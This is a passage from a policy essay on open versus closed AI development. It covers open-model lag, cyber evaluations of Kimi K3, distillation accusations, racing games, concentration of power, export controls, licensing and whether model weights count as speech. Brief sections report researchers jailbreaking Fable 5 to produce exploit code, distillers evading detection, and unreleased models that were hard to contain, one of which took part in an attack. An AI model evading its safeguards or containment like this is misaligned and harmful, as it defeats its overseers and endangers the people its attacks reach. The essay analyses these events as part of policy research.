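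The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If closed models improve twice as fast as before, an open model six months behind is twice as far behind in what it can do. This may already have happened in hacking, where in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

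### Kimi K3 as a test

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the company itself ranked the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and ahead of the others it tested. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on popular tests in a way that somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere.

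The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The average for the leading American models on that test comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

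| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | about 76% |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in ExploitBench, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

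The two institutes did not convert these scores into a lag in months. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had matched a closed model from February on the short tasks, so a lag of about five months or less is plausible if the tests measure similar skills. But K3 was less than half as good as the American leaders at building attacks, though it had beaten Fable 5 in blind tests of one kind of coding. A single figure for the lag is therefore a poor guide to any particular danger. The July scores also predate Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which made further gains in security work.

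### Three ways to catch up

A rival can discover the same thing independently, as the Paris and Columbia groups did in 1939. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a company that has seen a competitor succeed can spend heavily on the same goal with less fear of failure. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce credited the country's AI progress to years of basic research and argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to have been copied from them.

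The second route is theft, which can involve secrets other than a model's weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The case concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres. Like Fuchs's papers, such secrets would save a rival time, but the rival would still have to build the expensive part.

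The third route, distillation, requires only access to a model, which its developer sells. The copier collects the model's answers to many questions, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model on them. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, or with others' when the terms allow it.

Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of using fraud to extract Claude's capabilities. Its largest allegation is in a letter to US senators dated 10 June 2026, which Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy ordinary customer might have, which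 helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six companies. They said distillation is "the core" of how these companies develop AI. Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The six also include Z.AI and DeepSeek, which made the two open models in the AISI study.

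Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the September advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The denials came from the Chinese government. An embassy spokesman called the advisory an attack on China's AI development. The commerce ministry had responded to earlier American threats of sanctions by saying that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models.

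The ministry's point about timing is weaker than it looks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during a campaign by MiniMax, another of the six, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, copying can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. However, the number of exchanges does not show how much of a model's ability came from them, and Anthropic and the other American companies have a commercial interest in the answer. The allegations are detailed enough to make large-scale distillation likely, but they do not establish that the Chinese companies would be far behind without it.

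Closed developers can try to block distillation, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. Others, including Uren (2026) in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubt this. According to the September advisory, copiers whose route was blocked switched to another. Existing export controls don't help much, because asking a model questions over the internet does not count as exporting it, as a former US export official told Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

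### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. How much they can do in that time depends on how fast they work. At the rate they patched flaws in 2026, open-source maintainers would fix about 12 per cent of a backlog in four months and 21 per cent in seven. Anthropic's business customers worked much faster, and four months is plenty of time for companies like them. Four months is too short to develop a vaccine, even at the record pace of 2020.

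A lag of a few months is more useful if it recurs with each new model. As long as closed models stay ahead, defenders with access to them can search each new version of their software for flaws with a better tool than most attackers have. They lose this advantage if an attacker steals the closed model or the developer withholds it from defenders too. Even a long delay doesn't guarantee that governments will use the time well. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and the great powers failed to agree on international control in that time.

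### If closed developers stopped releasing models

A company worried about copying could keep its best models for its own use, leaving distillers no new answers to train on. The lag should then grow if the American agencies are right about how much Chinese companies depend on distillation, and hardly change if the commerce ministry is right. Holloway estimated when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without its spies, but nobody has made a comparable estimate for Chinese AI without distillation.

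Kimi K3's uneven results are weak evidence that it learned largely from the answers of closed models. It came close to the leaders in coding, which closed companies sell to everyone, but was far behind in building attacks, where those companies' safeguards block many requests. The Decoder suggests that this kind of learning, called distillation, may explain the gap. The gap might also exist because Kimi K3's developer cared more about customers who write software.

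Withdrawal would also deprive closed developers of much of the income that pays for their next model, which could slow them down and let others catch up. Thieves would have even more reason to steal their weights, and a company that suddenly stopped selling its best model would give rivals the kind of hint that Flerov found in the library. Most defenders would lose access along with the distillers, though a developer could give selected defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

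Withdrawal would probably lengthen the lag, since it closes the easiest of the three routes, but the other two would stay open. The public would also find it harder to tell how long the lag was. AISI can compare open models only with the closed models it can test, so if companies kept their best models internal, open models could appear to have caught up while those internal models were moving further ahead.

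## Development races and concentration of power

A developer's lead over its rivals gives defenders time to prepare and gives the developer time to make its own system safe before a rival overtakes it. Publishing the work shortens that lead. But a long lead is also risky, because a developer that nobody can catch could become dangerously powerful.

### How openness shortens the lead

Bostrom expects open development to make the race closer, because developers who share algorithms and code differ mainly in their data and computing power. More of them would then be near the front when very advanced AI arrives. In his example, making the system controllable takes six more months of work, which nobody can start until the rest of the system is running. A developer that is a year ahead can do this work and still finish first, but one that is only two months ahead would be overtaken while doing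 it, perhaps by a less careful rival.

The same problem arises if safety makes a system worse at its job. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals could accept the slower system while it looked for a better method, but a developer in a close race would lose if it did so. When more developers are near the lead, it is also more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for them all to agree to wait.

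A short lead over competitors matters less if developers can do most of the safety work earlier, on weaker models. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee a long lead. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Companies in a close race can still slow down a little. In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model over possible hacking risks, while Anthropic said its models needed no pause if it followed its safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). But a company that delays a release can keep using and improving the model internally. Bostrom's worry is about pausing development, which would set a company back much further in the race.

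### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small game in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has four variables:

- *n*, the number of teams;
- *c*, a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ;
- *s*, the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

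"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between teams to build AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

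Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and both choose complete safety. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/2. But it wins half the time, and each win now carries a chance ε of disaster, so it also loses about ε/2. Neither team gains by reducing safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

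If each team knows only its own capability, it does best by setting its safety level to half that capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3.

If both capabilities are public, the leader knows that its rival could drop all precautions to catch up. To stay ahead, it therefore limits its safety level to its margin over the rival. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With 1.8 and 0.6, the margin is more than 1 and the leader can be completely safe. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

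Openness could plausibly change three of the variables, though it is not one itself. Shared code would make capabilities more alike (smaller μ) and let more teams compete (larger *n*). It might also build trust (smaller *e*), and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology for that purpose. The table applies their formulas to invented cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
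|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capabilities half as spread out (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half as spread out, and half the enmity (μ = 1, e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When rivals know each other's capabilities, halving the spread in ability between them raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent, and halving their enmity as well brings it back to exactly 42. The game therefore doesn't show whether openness is safer or riskier in general. Sharing code makes the race more dangerous if it brings rivals closer in ability without making them much less hostile, which seems the more likely result between the United States and China.

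### Is it better not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge of capabilities could increase the danger. In their safest case, teams don't know even their own capabilities, which is unrealistic because developers know at least roughly how good they are. The third row of the table shows that making capabilities public can be safer than leaving each team to guess the other's.

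*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the best performer always wins. In its model, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in c − s and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57 per cent chance of winning when m = 1 and a 95 per cent chance when m = 10.

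Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about rivals' progress has two opposite effects. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close. The first effect is larger unless small leads are highly decisive. Ignorance of a rival's progress can also fuel a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to promote the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

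Another assumption is that teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, whereas AI companies release several models a year and watch their rivals closely. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible when the better model gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is neither very low nor very high, the firms can keep to a safe pace because each expects that speeding up would make the other start racing.

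That threat works less well when firms hide their internal models. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and let *L* be the time before a rival sees a new model. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before anyone can respond. If g is one half and models stay hidden for a year, the lead equals six months of progress at top speed.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in firms, such as METR, could shorten the delay. The firms would then be open about their capabilities without releasing code or weights. This would make restraint possible but not guarantee it, since both firms might still race. If the risk of disaster to the firms is low enough, transparency will not make them hold back.

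Their game better describes companies that expect to compete for years. Armstrong and colleagues' game fits the final stage of a winner-take-all race, when the leader has more reason to hide how close the race is.

Both games probably understate the effect of extra competitors, since Fudenberg and Koh allow only two firms and Armstrong and colleagues fix the number in advance. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that when enough firms compete, they race to build human-level AI even if they expect its arrival to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) explains that a firm that stayed out would suffer any catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Free code and weights make it cheaper to enter the race.

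### Which developers choose to open

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) studies when openness is in a developer's own interest. It assumes that each developer cares only about its position relative to its best rival. When a developer opens its model, outsiders fix bugs and make improvements, and the developer's reputation attracts staff. Its rivals gain too, because they can study the model and build on it. A developer therefore opens its model if its own gain is larger than the rise in its best rival's position.

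Suppose developer A has a score of 100, B has 95 and C has 80. If A opened its model, A would gain 3 points, B 6 and C 10. A's lead over B would shrink from 5 points to 2, so A keeps its model closed. If C opened its model, C would gain 4 points, A 1 and B 2. C would then be 17 points behind A instead of 20, so C opens its model.

This fits the pattern of 2026, when Chinese companies just behind the leaders published the weights of their best models and the American leaders did not. It also suggests that the most likely releases do the least to narrow the gap between the top companies. C's release reduces A's lead over B only from 5 points to 4, whereas A's would reduce it to 2. A release by a company in B's position could matter more.

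Mladenovic and colleagues' model has no variable for safety and treats total scientific progress as the social goal. By that standard, A should release its work, because doing so would add 19 points across the three developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, the same release would eliminate most of the lead that A could have used to take precautions.

Open models could also slow the race by making it less profitable. The blog post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* tentatively concludes that, if anything, they reduce racing. If a customer values the best closed model at $10 a day and a free one at $8, the closed developer can charge only $2. That leaves less money for training the next model, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to get further ahead quickly, so the net effect could go either way.

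### A leader without rivals

Bostrom's main point on the other side is that a closer race makes one developer less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Preventing such a monopoly was one of the original reasons for founding OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of its founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Concentrated control of AI could remove a check on power as well as raise prices. A government that wants to do something its people oppose normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse or leak the plan. A government or company whose AI could do their work would need far fewer of them. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Anthropic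 still needs its engineers, but a company that needed only a handful would have few potential whistleblowers.

*Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* argues that the first state with AI able to dominate others militarily, economically or in cyberspace would threaten all other states, either by coercing them or by losing control of the system. Rivals who expected this might attack first. If they did not, the leading state could use its lead to stop anyone from catching up, and its rule might become permanent.

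The racing models leave out most of the risk from concentrated power. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a well-controlled AI in the hands of a tyrant counts as a success, and the problem appears only as a high value for enmity. Anyone who uses the game to argue for protecting the leader's margin assumes that the leader will use that margin to improve safety rather than to entrench itself.

Competition between companies doesn't always limit a state's power. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute in which Anthropic refused its demands on safety grounds. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the agreement could still allow surveillance of American citizens. A government with a good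 enough open-weight model would not need either company's permission.

Bostrom also doubts that many AI systems would keep people safe. Systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw. Competition among modern humans did not help the other human species that once lived alongside them. More independent owners of advanced AI would mean more chances for someone to build a weapon that nobody can defend against. A few owners could agree on limits more easily, though they could also agree to exclude everyone else.

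### Keeping the strongest models inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said many employees no longer thought the strongest models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether.

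Internal use keeps a model away from criminals and distillers, but it doesn't prevent harm from a model its developer can't control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's unreleased model, for example, had already taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Secrecy could also concentrate power without anyone planning it. A company can use a hidden model to write code and produce training data for the next one, while its rivals and the public have only older models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already using the unreleased Model 2 heavily for such work in August. Anthropic called it an exploratory version of a kind it routinely trains without intending to release, and the improvement over earlier models was smaller than the jump to Mythos Preview.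 Model 2 is therefore not evidence of a runaway lead, but a company that had one could describe its model in much the same way.

Some people think the companies could keep the models and sell what they produce, such as scientific results. Customers would get many of the benefits, but the companies would choose which problems the models worked on. Outsiders would also struggle to tell how capable the models were. For example, an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

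Mills found employees who feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If those employees are right, internal-only use would require more trust in executives who put profit first. A company that uses its strongest models only internally should therefore have to accept more inspection than one that sells them, because customers and independent researchers can't examine the models themselves.

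### Chips as a limit on open weights

Anyone can copy published weights, but running them takes hardware, so open weights would not give everyone the same power. A laboratory with 64 specialised processors, the recommended minimum for Kimi K3, could run one copy of the model, while a company with 64,000 could run a thousand copies and set them all to work on one project.

Bostrom expected that if everyone had the algorithms, computing power would matter more, so influence would follow existing wealth and political power more closely. He thought some people might prefer that to rule by whichever company happened to make a breakthrough, since many countries own computers and governments can regulate them. But if computing power is already plentiful and only one last idea is missing, openness could help a small group win, because the group could add that idea to everything others had published.

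Open weights also spread only the models that somebody has already paid to train. If the few organisations able to afford the next training run stopped publishing their weights, everyone else would be left with a model that became less useful every month, and amateurs could not keep up by adapting it.

Published weights still provide some protection. If a hospital runs its own copy of a model, the developer cannot cut off access, raise the price or quietly change how the model behaves. Several hosting companies can offer the same model, so a customer without its own chips can switch between them. These protections limit a company's everyday power over its customers, but they would do little against a government or company with a much stronger hidden model and most of the world's chips.

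### What would show which danger is larger

The most useful number would be the time gap between the best internal model at the leading company and the best model available to its nearest rival. A gap of a few weeks would make a monopoly unlikely and leave the leader almost no time to pause, while a growing gap of a year or more would make a monopoly likely and give the leader time to pause. Evaluators with access to several companies could estimate this gap, which can't be determined from release dates.

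Bostrom's argument for protecting the lead depends on what companies do with it. The argument is strong if they test for longer when they are well ahead and cut tests short when a rival gets close. If their safety work is the same either way, a longer lead mainly gives them more power. Companies could largely settle this by giving evaluators their planned and actual testing schedules and the reasons for each change.

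Researchers could test how much chips matter by giving one open-weight model the same long research projects with computing budgets that differ a thousandfold. If the largest budget produced only slightly better work, publishing weights would spread a great deal of power. If results improved nearly in proportion to the budget, power would stay with whoever owned the data centres.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the effect of open development varies by release. Anthropic and OpenAI were close together while keeping their weights closed, so a trailing company's release probably did little to speed up the race between them. A leader that published its training methods would tighten the race more. Meanwhile, companies were using unreleased models for more of their own research, and outside evaluators could examine those models only with the companies' permission.

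## Policies that favour open or closed development

Governments influence openness mainly by making it harder or easier to publish. They can forbid a release, require a licence for it, fund public work or protect people who publish. Most of these policies are older than modern AI, so their weaknesses are fairly well known.

### Restricted data and the hydrogen bomb article

The strictest American secrecy law covers nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, information about designing atomic weapons or producing their fuel is "restricted data" unless the government declassifies it. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, but the Act also covers what a private citizen works out from library books. Lawyers therefore call restricted data "born secret".

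The government tested the law in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used public documents and interviews to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive* sent his article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication. In March Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, a greater harm than the damage to press freedom from wrongly blocking it.

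The injunction lasted six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that covered much of the same material as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether the law is constitutional.

By suing, the government had also revealed that Morland was broadly right. During the case, a researcher working for the defence found a report on hydrogen bombs, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. A born-secret law therefore does little to stop people who don't ask permission, and a single newspaper was enough to defeat it. The leak probably did little to spread hydrogen bombs, since anyone who wanted one still had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, a second barrier that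 software doesn't have.

### Export controls and published information

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). They usually favour closed development, because a company must know who is receiving its technology before it can tell whether it needs a licence.

American export controls exclude most software and information that is already public. *Milling the F/LOSS*, a study of how these rules treat open-source software, argues that regulators have in effect labelled public software as no threat to national security, whatever the code can do. The rules can therefore favour publishing software over sharing it privately. A company may need a licence to email controlled software to one engineer in China, but may not need one to post the same software publicly.

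The only American export control written for model weights followed the same pattern. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its list of controlled items. The rule did not cover open weights, or closed models weaker than the best open model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

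The government could narrow the exclusion for published information. In 2020 it did so for some computer files used to make guns, which now need a licence even if they are free on the internet. A similar rule for weights would in practice end open release. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

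*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if they apply at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that the government should drop controls that fail to achieve their aims and keep a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread.

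Export controls can even interfere with safety work. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk of such weapons. For example, a company that finds its AI model can explain something dangerous may hesitate to show the result to a foreign expert, even one on its own staff, if doing so could count as an export.

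### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

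The letter did not explain the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it.

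If Anthropic's tests are right, the marginal risk that prompted the order was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

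The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the restriction covered nearly all foreigners. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Someone who chats with Fable also never sees its weights or code.

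The government might reply that users can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because programmers can also work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet BIS does not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The order cut off hundreds of millions of people from the model within hours, including the defenders. The government could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7 this way, because its weights were already on other people's computers. Regulators can therefore act most easily against models that already have filters and monitoring, and a customer who fears another sudden shutdown has a reason to switch to an open model without those safeguards.

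Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls limit who can train or run large models, whether open or closed. They can give the leading companies more time for safety work by extending their advantage, but they also concentrate power in the countries and companies that have the chips.

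Chip controls may have had the unintended effect of making Chinese open releases more likely, even if they slowed the training of the models released. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups short of chips find it hard to serve customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own hardware, and the developer still gains attention and investment.

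Companies have got round the export controls on chips by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. In January 2026 BIS began requiring some applicants for chip licences to list their remote users in China and several other countries.

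A rule that took effect on 19 November went further. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.

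"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That many chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. But 760 chips are more than enough to run existing models, so the rule makes it harder to train the next Kimi while doing almost nothing to restrict use of the current one.

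### Licences before release

Licensing requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. It favours closed development because a licence to publish weights is effectively permanent, so a careful regulator would demand stronger evidence before granting one.

The United States has moved towards licensing without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for government review of leading models and stated that it was not creating a licence. Another article in Just Security argued that the president could not have created one without authority from Congress. Ten days after the order, the government used export law against Anthropic.

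On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that pressure from the administration had led it to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

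An unpublished standard is a serious defect because developers can't tell what would make a model acceptable, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies equally. The problem is worse for a small team planning an open release, which has no staff in Washington to ask.

Several bills would put licensing or something close to it into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

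| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards |

Federal proposals on state AI laws changed quickly between July and December. The original FRONTIER Act of July was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have let the federal government block models and banned separate state AI laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

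There is still disagreement over whether open models should be exempt from rules on reducing risk. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that the rules should apply to them, because even their ordinary use creates foreseeable dangers. That position is sensible for models near the frontier, but a fixed set of tests takes up a much larger share of a university's budget than of OpenAI's. The original FRONTIER Act tried to address this by varying its requirements with the developer's size.

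American licensing rules also do not bind a Chinese company that publishes model weights in China. Congress could stop American companies from hosting such a model, but a criminal could still download it.

### Are weights speech?

Any American limit on publication has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, meaning orders or licensing requirements that block speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers.

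The leading case on software concerned encryption. In the early 1990s, United States export rules treated strong encryption programs as weapons. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, the State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal court ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals court agreed and held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint.

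*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than people often assume. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules on encryption before the rehearing. Other programmers had already found a way around those rules, which did not cover printed books. In 1997 they exported the source code of PGP, an encryption program, on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

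The 1999 ruling also relied on the fact that programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Kimi K3's weights would fill about 560 million pages if printed at one character per parameter and 5,000 characters a page, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them.

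Others disagree, for several reasons:

- An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that language models are a form of "pure speech" because developers build them from human expression. Laws restricting them would then have to pass the strictest test that courts apply.
- Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as which data to train on.
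- Researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, so weights can carry information to people who have the right tools.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position on whether AI safety laws violate the First Amendment. When a chatbot says that Paul is the best Beatle, nobody at the company needs to hold that opinion, so the output is hard to treat as one person speaking to another. Some AI laws could still be unconstitutional.

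*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It treats government classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, and limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, similar to a licence. If this is right, the US government could restrict the release of weights more easily than the research behind them.

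A court could also accept that weights are partly speech and still allow limits aimed at what the weights do. In 2001 an appeals court took that approach to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because anyone could run the program to copy films.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building protections for speech into any licensing law without waiting for the courts to settle the question. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law does not protect the film. The June letter to Anthropic included none of these protections. Adding them would add little burden for a regulator with good evidence, and would make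 the law less likely to fail its first serious court challenge.

### Public computers, data and grants

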